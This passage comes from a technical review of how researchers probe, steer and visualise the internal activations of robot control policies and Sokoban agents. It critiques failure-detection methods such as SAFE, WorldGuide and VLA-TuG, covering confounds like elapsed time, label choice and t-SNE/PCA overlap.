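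They did not compare their controller with random pushes of equal size. This matters most for the choices between objects, because the unmodified policy picked the banana in 52% of rollouts and even a random push might have tipped it consistently towards one object. Steering towards the fork as well would have been informative. They did test both directions for how high the robot lifts an object, with an upper limit of 10 cm in one experiment and a lower limit of 20 cm in another. The controller made the robot obey each limit much more often while keeping task success high, which is hard to explain as general disruption.

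### Projecting out the action directions

Grant and colleagues tested whether the policy needs the directions found by probes. They trained a linear probe for each dimension of the robot's action, such as movement along one axis or the opening of the gripper, and the probes explained 97% to 98% of the variance. They then projected out the probe directions, which by construction reduced the explained variance to about zero. When they ran the policy with these directions removed, the rollouts failed, and they concluded that the network relies on information in those directions.

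The conclusion is plausible, because a policy needs information about its next action. But they report neither a success rate for this test nor a comparison with removing equally large random components, so general damage to the policy could partly explain the failures.

In the same study, the researchers also used sparse autoencoders to switch off features in π0.5 that distinguished tasks involving a concept, such as a particular object, from other tasks. The success rate stayed at 93%, but it fell by 14 percentage points when they instead switched off features that tracked the movement commands. Features that identified the task well were therefore not necessarily ones the policy needed.

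If removing a direction leaves the success rate unchanged, the policy may still use the information, because another copy may exist elsewhere in the network. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task across the models they studied. They attribute this to concepts being spread redundantly over several features.

### Planned moves in Sokoban

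In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays the game. The network's memory, called the cell state, has 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. One linear probe used a square's 32 numbers in one layer to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another used them to predict how the player would next step onto the square. Both were far more accurate than probes that received the board instead.

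The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, often form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different plans by changing the cell state along the probe directions.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent of this type and measured both accuracy and steering on hard levels. To impose a direction at a square, they raised that direction's probe score to a fixed value and set the alternatives' scores to zero.

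| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked | At least one of the alternatives worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the last column, the agent gets several chances because it refuses some pushes that would trap a box. Even so, the gap between the top two rows is much larger than we would expect from their difference in accuracy. The boxes' movements contain most of the information needed to solve a level, so the agent may work out its own steps from them. If so, the direction for the player's movement reflects a consequence of the plan, and editing it would not change the plan.

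The results also depended on how the edit was made. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector, but Taufeeque and colleagues needed a version with adjustable strength to see effects on hard levels. They chose the strength that worked best for each probe, since edits that were too weak did nothing and edits that were too strong made the agent act at random. They also suspect that some edits failed because they changed only one square, while the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. When they stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually found a better one.

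### What the result says about the axis

Successful steering shows that, in the tested states, the layers after the tested one respond to movement along the axis. The axis may still have the wrong name, because steering along an accurate probe axis may also change something else, such as brightness, that produces the effect.

It also doesn't show that natural differences along the axis cause the failures in the plot. Pushing a red dot into the blue region leaves all its perpendicular coordinates unchanged, so the new activation may be unlike any the policy normally produces. Grant and colleagues measured how unusual their copied activations were, using a distance that accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction. At one layer, the average distance was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations.

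A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the direction may have been added at the wrong layer. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and tried to restore the goal by adding a single direction to the instruction tokens. This failed at layers 9 and 13 of the vision-language network. At layer 2, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction of the same size. The policy evidently uses the instruction in early layers, even though a probe can still recover it from much later ones.

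In SmolVLA, adding a single direction averaged over the tokens restored the goal in none of 150 episodes, while adding a different vector at each token position restored it in 26 of 50. A plot of averaged activations could therefore show an axis that separates the instructions but can't steer the robot, even though the policy uses the information that was averaged.

An axis that classifies well but steers badly can still be useful for monitoring. If its score predicts failure on held-out tasks, an operator can stop the robot before it fails, whether or not the policy uses that direction. But it would be wrong to call the axis "the direction that makes the policy fail", and pushing activations back along it may not prevent the failure.

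A policy can also respond strongly to a direction along which the recorded rollouts hardly differ, and a plot on that axis would show successes and failures mixed together. A caption that claims the policy uses a direction therefore needs to report the size of the steering effect, the size of the effect from random pushes of equal size, and the held-out ROC-AUC.

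## Success and failure in robot policies, plotted both ways

*SAFE* uses t-SNE to map the activations of three VLAs and trains failure detectors on the same activations. How clearly a map separated successes from failures did not always match how well the detector performed. The mismatch was widest for a physical robot, where successes and failures are mixed together on the map but the detector told them apart well on the tasks it had trained on.

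### Four maps and a detector

The activations come from each policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into commands. In simulation, the policies made 50 attempts at each of the ten long tasks in LIBERO-10. On the map for π0-FAST, failed rollouts of different tasks end up in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the dots stay outside this zone until the robot drops a pot, then move into it. The map for π0 also has one such region. For OpenVLA, which OpenVLA-OFT builds on, the failures form small groups scattered across the map. For a Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 real tasks, successes and failures do not visibly separate.

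One of the detectors, SAFE-MLP, is a two-layer network trained on successful and failed rollouts. The table compares it with a simpler method that trains no network. That method takes an activation's average distance to its nearest neighbours among successful training steps and subtracts its average distance to the nearest failed ones. It uses labels but otherwise relies on much the same information as t-SNE. The figures are ROC-AUC in per cent, and "seen" refers to new rollouts of the training tasks.

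| Policy and setting | t-SNE map | Neighbour distance, seen / unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen / unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | One shared failure region | 92.0 / 84.1 | 90.1 / 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | One shared failure region | 75.6 / 70.7 | 73.5 / 73.3 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | Small scattered groups | 66.0 / 55.2 | 72.7 / 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | No clear separation | 80.4 / 60.3 | 86.8 / 64.2 |

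On seen tasks, the score was low for π0 and high for the Franka arm, the opposite of what one would expect from the maps. The neighbour method also reached 80.4% on the Franka arm, so failures and successes did have different neighbours in latent space.

One possible reason the map doesn't show this is that a detector can add up small differences over a whole rollout. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to see in a scatter plot, but summing over 400 independent steps would separate the classes by two standard deviations. Steps in a real rollout are correlated, so the gain is smaller. SAFE-MLP sums its scores over time, and the neighbour method was tested with both summed and unsummed scores.

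The difference transferred poorly to unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that the 13 real tasks are so varied that failure does not mean the same thing across them. This would explain both the missing failure zone and the 64.2% result. But failures could still have formed a separate group within each task, and the map does not clearly show this either.

The 86.8% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the training settings by their performance on the same rollouts. The real rollouts also ran for a fixed time, even if the robot had already finished, so the detector could do better by recognising a completed task. In two successful examples, the detector's score stops rising once the task is complete. Telling the tasks apart would not have helped, because the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each one.

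The figures for π0 are less certain. It succeeded in 85.2% of its 500 rollouts, which leaves 74 failures, or about 22 in an average set of three unseen tasks. The ROC-AUC on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points across different choices of those tasks.

The maps also reflect what each policy does when it fails. π0-FAST's movements become unstable, and the arm ends up in odd positions outside the camera's view. The camera images from these failures look alike whatever the task, so it is unsurprising that the failures share a region of the map. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in one place, so its activations are nearly identical and form a tight group. A map from an untrained copy of each network would show how much of this grouping comes from the images alone.

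SAFE-MLP must also use information that the failure zone does not show. It flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step, when nothing had yet gone wrong, so it could only have relied on the task, the starting layout or the policy's first plan.

### A clock can pass for a failure signal

In LIBERO, where only failing rollouts run to the time limit, elapsed time alone can identify the failures. The problem is especially easy to see with SAFE-MLP, whose score after t steps is

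s_t = σ(g(x₁)) + σ(g(x₂)) + … + σ(g(x_t)),

where g is the network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Suppose the network has learned nothing and contributes 0.5 at every step. A success that ends after 300 steps scores 150, and a failure that runs for 500 scores 250. Every failure outranks every success, for a perfect ROC-AUC.

*SAFE* removes this advantage by scoring each rollout only up to the length of the task's shortest one. If that length is 250 steps, both rollouts score 125. But the evaluation then doesn't count detections of failures that begin later. Some failed rollouts looked fine to a human annotator until time ran out, so a low score may only mean that the policy had not visibly failed by the cut-off.

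Tasks still have different cut-offs, so if researchers pool them, a summed score ranks long tasks above short ones. This improves the detector's results whenever long tasks fail more often. Another way to keep rollout length from revealing the outcome is to let successful rollouts continue for a fixed time, as on the Franka arm, but this adds images of finished tasks to the data.

The researchers describe the cut-off for the scores but not for the maps. On the π0-FAST map, the dots of a failed rollout shade from blue to red as time passes, so a deep red dot marks a late step in a failed rollout. If the map includes steps after the cut-off, some of its reddest dots come from times that no successful rollout reached. The 90.1% score is better evidence than the map that failure differs from success before the cut-off.

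SAFE-MLP does not provide a probe axis for a plot, because the network g is nonlinear and the score sums over time.

### Late success and impending failure

Another way to control for time is to compare late moments with each other. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a world model that predicts visual features of the next moment from recent camera frames and the robot's actions. The predictions were reduced to 64 principal components, and a logistic regression was trained on them. This classifier is linear, so its weight vector could serve as a plot axis, but it was trained on the world model's predictions rather than the activations of the robot's policy.

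One class consisted of short clips from the 7.5 seconds before an annotated mistake, and the other of clips from the last 30% of successful runs. The probe scored only episodes it had not been fitted on, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87 on 109 failed and 100 successful LIBERO episodes. Learning to associate late moments with failure would not produce this result, because the successful clips are also late.

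The two classes can still differ in how far the task has progressed. A robot may make its mistake while reaching for the first object, whereas a successful run near its end shows the objects almost in place. Within successful runs alone, Liu and colleagues found that the predictions separated early from late clips with a ROC-AUC of 0.86. Progress is therefore about as easy to read from the predictions as the outcome is, and it may account for part of the 0.87.

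The researchers trained the world model in two stages, and in the second they pushed its predictions for successes and failures apart. This raised the ROC-AUC for outcome from 0.78 to 0.87, while the ROC-AUC for progress, the control, went from 0.87 to 0.86. The extra separation is therefore unlikely to come from a better representation of progress. It comes from training with labels, so the outcome score of 0.87 does not measure what a world model would learn without them.

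In that second stage, Liu and colleagues matched each successful clip with a failed run of the same task whose mistake came at nearly the same time step, choosing the one that looked most similar. They then used the world model's feedback to train a policy, which succeeded in 85.7% of rollouts on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. When failures of the same task were chosen at random, the success rate was 78.3%, below the 80.1% of a policy trained without the world model. They attribute this to random pairs differing in layout and progress, which the model learned to separate instead of success and failure. A probe axis fitted to unmatched rollouts could also end up tracking layout or progress.

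A probe's score can also reflect how the recordings were made. In a separate test with 22 successful and 20 failed attempts at stacking blocks, the ROC-AUC was 0.997 even for clips from early in the rollout. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that signs of failure are present from the start. But they gathered the failures for their training data by displacing objects, adding noise to the controls and running half-trained policies. If the failures in this test came from such runs and the successes from expert demonstrations, a probe could score well by distinguishing the two kinds of run. Recording both classes from the same version of the policy under the same starting conditions would rule this out.

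### Steps before and after the mistake

Steps after a mistake can dominate an axis fitted to whole rollouts. Suppose that before a mistake, a failing rollout's activations differ from those of successful rollouts by 1 unit along one direction. After the mistake, they differ by 5 units along a perpendicular direction instead. The activations have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and half the steps in failing rollouts come before the mistake.

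Averaged over all steps, failures differ from successes by (0.5, 2.5). Along the axis through these two averages, the steps after the mistake lie 4.9 units from the successes, but those before it lie only 0.2 units away, so the ROC-AUC for the earlier steps is 0.56. An axis fitted to the earlier steps alone would raise it to 0.76. In a plot of all the steps, successes and failures would look better separated on the axis through the averages, even though that axis gives almost no warning of failure.

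Podolinsky and colleagues measured this effect by training VLA-TuG on differently labelled steps. For each possible threshold, they computed the share of failures that triggered an alarm at or before the mistake and the share of successes that triggered a false alarm. They then averaged the first share over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100. Chance is about 20, not 50, because a detector that picks rollouts at random and raises the alarm at the first step scores 20. The table gives the results for GR00T on LIBERO-X.

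| Steps labelled as failure | Familiar tasks | 43 unseen tasks | Unseen skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps before the mistake | 67.9 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before it | 48.8 | 39.9 | 25.5 |
| All steps of a failed rollout | 49.7 | 38.4 | 21.6 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before it and all steps after | 24.1 | 31.3 | 17.0 |

The third row uses the labels that SAFE's detectors are trained on. In the second and fourth rows, the early steps of failed rollouts count as successes, which may train the detector to ignore early signs of failure. The choice of labels made a large difference on familiar tasks and unseen skills, but on the 43 unseen tasks the first three rows are within two points of one another.

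The advantage of the first labelling is also less clear for π0.5 on LIBERO-10, where labelling every step scored slightly higher on both familiar and unseen tasks, but by less than the results varied between splits.

Gemini's timestamps for the mistakes are uncertain, so Podolinsky and colleagues shifted them all later by up to two seconds and recomputed the scores. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG gained 2.1 to 2.4 points and its ranking among the methods did not change. On the real robot, VLA-TuG had led by less than a point, and after a one-second shift it fell behind SAFE-LSTM, the recurrent version of SAFE's detector.

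### PCA in a space shaped by labels

Podolinsky and colleagues used PCA to plot four kinds of vector, three of which come from inside VLA-TuG. One is the 256-number state of its recurrent layer. The other two are 64-number hidden layers, one in the part of the network that scores failure and one in the part that classifies the type of failure.

The axes were fitted only to steps before the mistake, and the dots were coloured by outcome or by type of failure. The layer that classifies the type of failure is trained only on failures, so its dots were coloured only by type.

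The plots of these three spaces are hybrids, because PCA chooses the axes but labels have shaped the space. The score comes from a weighted sum of the 64 hidden numbers, so training tends to push failures and successes apart along the direction those weights define. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, PCA showed the separation between the classes once their averages were more than about 9.8 units apart. Training can widen the gap past such a threshold, so that the classes separate on the leading components even if they overlapped in the policy's own activations.

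Such a separation would show that the detector learned to separate the classes, not that failure was a main source of variation in the policy. The unseen tasks are a better test of whether it learned this than the training rollouts. VLA-TuG has 6.6 million parameters and learned from roughly 1,100 LIBERO-X rollouts, so it could memorise many of their outcomes, which would make separation on those rollouts weak evidence.

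VLA-TuG also learns to predict failure-type labels and text descriptions of what the robot is doing, so both shape its recurrent state. Removing these two tasks had no consistent effect on how early it detected failures. Groups by failure type in the recurrent state could therefore result from training on those labels without helping the detector give a warning.

The plots also include an ellipse for each class, drawn one standard deviation from its average. If the dots are normally distributed, the ellipse contains only 39% of them. When two such classes have equal, circular spread and their ellipses just touch, their averages are two standard deviations apart, and even the best boundary between them puts 16% of the dots on the wrong side. The dots are therefore a better guide to overlap than the ellipses.

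Dropping the steps after the mistake prevents accidents from dominating the plot, but it also means that red dots stop at the mistake while blue ones continue until the task is complete. On LIBERO-X, 37% of failures involve the wrong object, and these mistakes come 5.8 seconds into the rollout on average. Such a rollout contributes about 14 red dots, all from its opening phase. A region with only blue dots could therefore just contain the later phases of the task.

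The recurrent state makes this more likely because it changes during the rollout and can encode elapsed time. Comparing failures and successes only at the same step would remove the imbalance in time, but not every difference in progress.

The early-detection score is much less vulnerable to this problem. A detector that flagged every opening phase would also flag successful rollouts. A detector that raised an alarm at a fixed time would miss failures whose mistakes came earlier and raise false alarms in successes that lasted longer. So the two classes could look well separated in a plot even if the detector scored no better than chance.

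### What carries over to unseen tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues gave several other detectors the same 6,144-number vectors, so the geometry of the latent space can be compared with what a trained network can extract from it. The neighbour method comes from SAFE. Another method reduces the vectors with PCA, summarises the successful and failed steps by a few cluster centres each, and checks which class has the centre closest to a given step. This is roughly what a person does when reading a PCA plot, except that the method uses more than two components.

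| Method | Familiar tasks | 43 unseen tasks | Unseen combinations | Unseen skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 64.6 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| Neighbour distance | 70.5 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Cluster centres after PCA | 31.7 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 20.7 |

"Unseen combinations" are tasks that combine familiar skills, objects and places in new ways. The column for familiar tasks shows scores from the split with 43 unseen tasks. Familiar-task scores in the other two splits differ from these by at most about six points.

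On familiar tasks, the neighbour method did better than either trained network. A new failure there tends to lie near old failures of the same task, so the method can detect it without learning what the failures have in common. On unseen combinations and skills, the method did no better than chance. A t-SNE map of familiar tasks could therefore show convincing groups of failures that don't help predict failures on a new task.

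The cluster centres scored far below the individual neighbours on familiar tasks. The PCA step, the clustering or both may have discarded information. Either way, the coarse layout of the leading components contained much less information about failure than the fine detail of the full space.

VLA-TuG kept more of its advantage on unseen tasks, but its score still fell from 67.9 to 40.2. Chance is 20, so it lost more than half of its margin above chance. SAFE-LSTM scored about the same on those 43 tasks, so VLA-TuG's advantage appears only for unseen combinations and skills. On a real Kinova arm with eight tasks, VLA-TuG scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on a held-out one, not far above chance. The Franka results in *SAFE* follow the same pattern.

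All these scores depend on which tasks the researchers held out. On the 43 unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's standard deviation over three runs was 1.2 points, but all three runs used the same tasks. The standard deviation was 7.0 for the eight splits by skill, which each held out different tasks.

### Overlap that no axis can remove

Some of the overlap in these plots would remain under any projection, because a failed rollout can contain many steps that are just like those of a success. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, met this problem while training a network to choose between several actions proposed by a VLA. The network learns from rollouts labelled only by their final outcome. If successes and failures are equally common in training, the best possible score for a state and action is

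f = ρ₊ / (ρ₊ + ρ₋),

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the densities of that state and action in successful and failed rollouts. When the robot is moving its arm through free space, the two densities may be nearly equal. The score is then about 0.5, and neither a linear probe nor a larger network can do better.

This can make a useful detector look poor when researchers evaluate it on individual steps. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 to the 80% of steps that are routine, and scores the other 20% as 1 in failed rollouts and 0 in successful ones. A random step from a failed rollout outranks a random step from a successful one in 36% of pairs and ties in 64%, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.68. But if every rollout has both kinds of step and is scored by its highest-scoring step, every failure gets 1 and every success gets 0.5, so the ROC-AUC for whole rollouts is 1. In a plot of all the steps, most of the red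 and blue dots would overlap.

Park and colleagues looked for the decisive steps without using the outcome. At each step they sampled several actions from the policy and measured how much the activations that produced them varied. In 500 rollouts of π0 on long LIBERO tasks, large variation was rare and confined to short periods, which tended to occur when the gripper was about to grasp or place something. The measure also correlated with how critical a step was in simulated rollouts.

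Giving these steps more weight in training helped the network choose better actions. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, π0.5 with 16 proposals per step succeeded in 54.7% of rollouts, compared with 50.6% when all steps had equal weight. On four tasks with a Franka arm, the success rates were 71.9% and 65.6%, each measured over 96 rollouts.

These experiments measure how well the network chooses actions, not how far apart successes and failures lie in a plot. But researchers could use the disagreement among the policy's proposals when drawing such a plot, by showing only the steps where it is highest or by drawing those dots larger. Disagreement is measured without using the outcome, so selecting steps this way would not sort them by success or failure, as picking the clearest-looking time window would.
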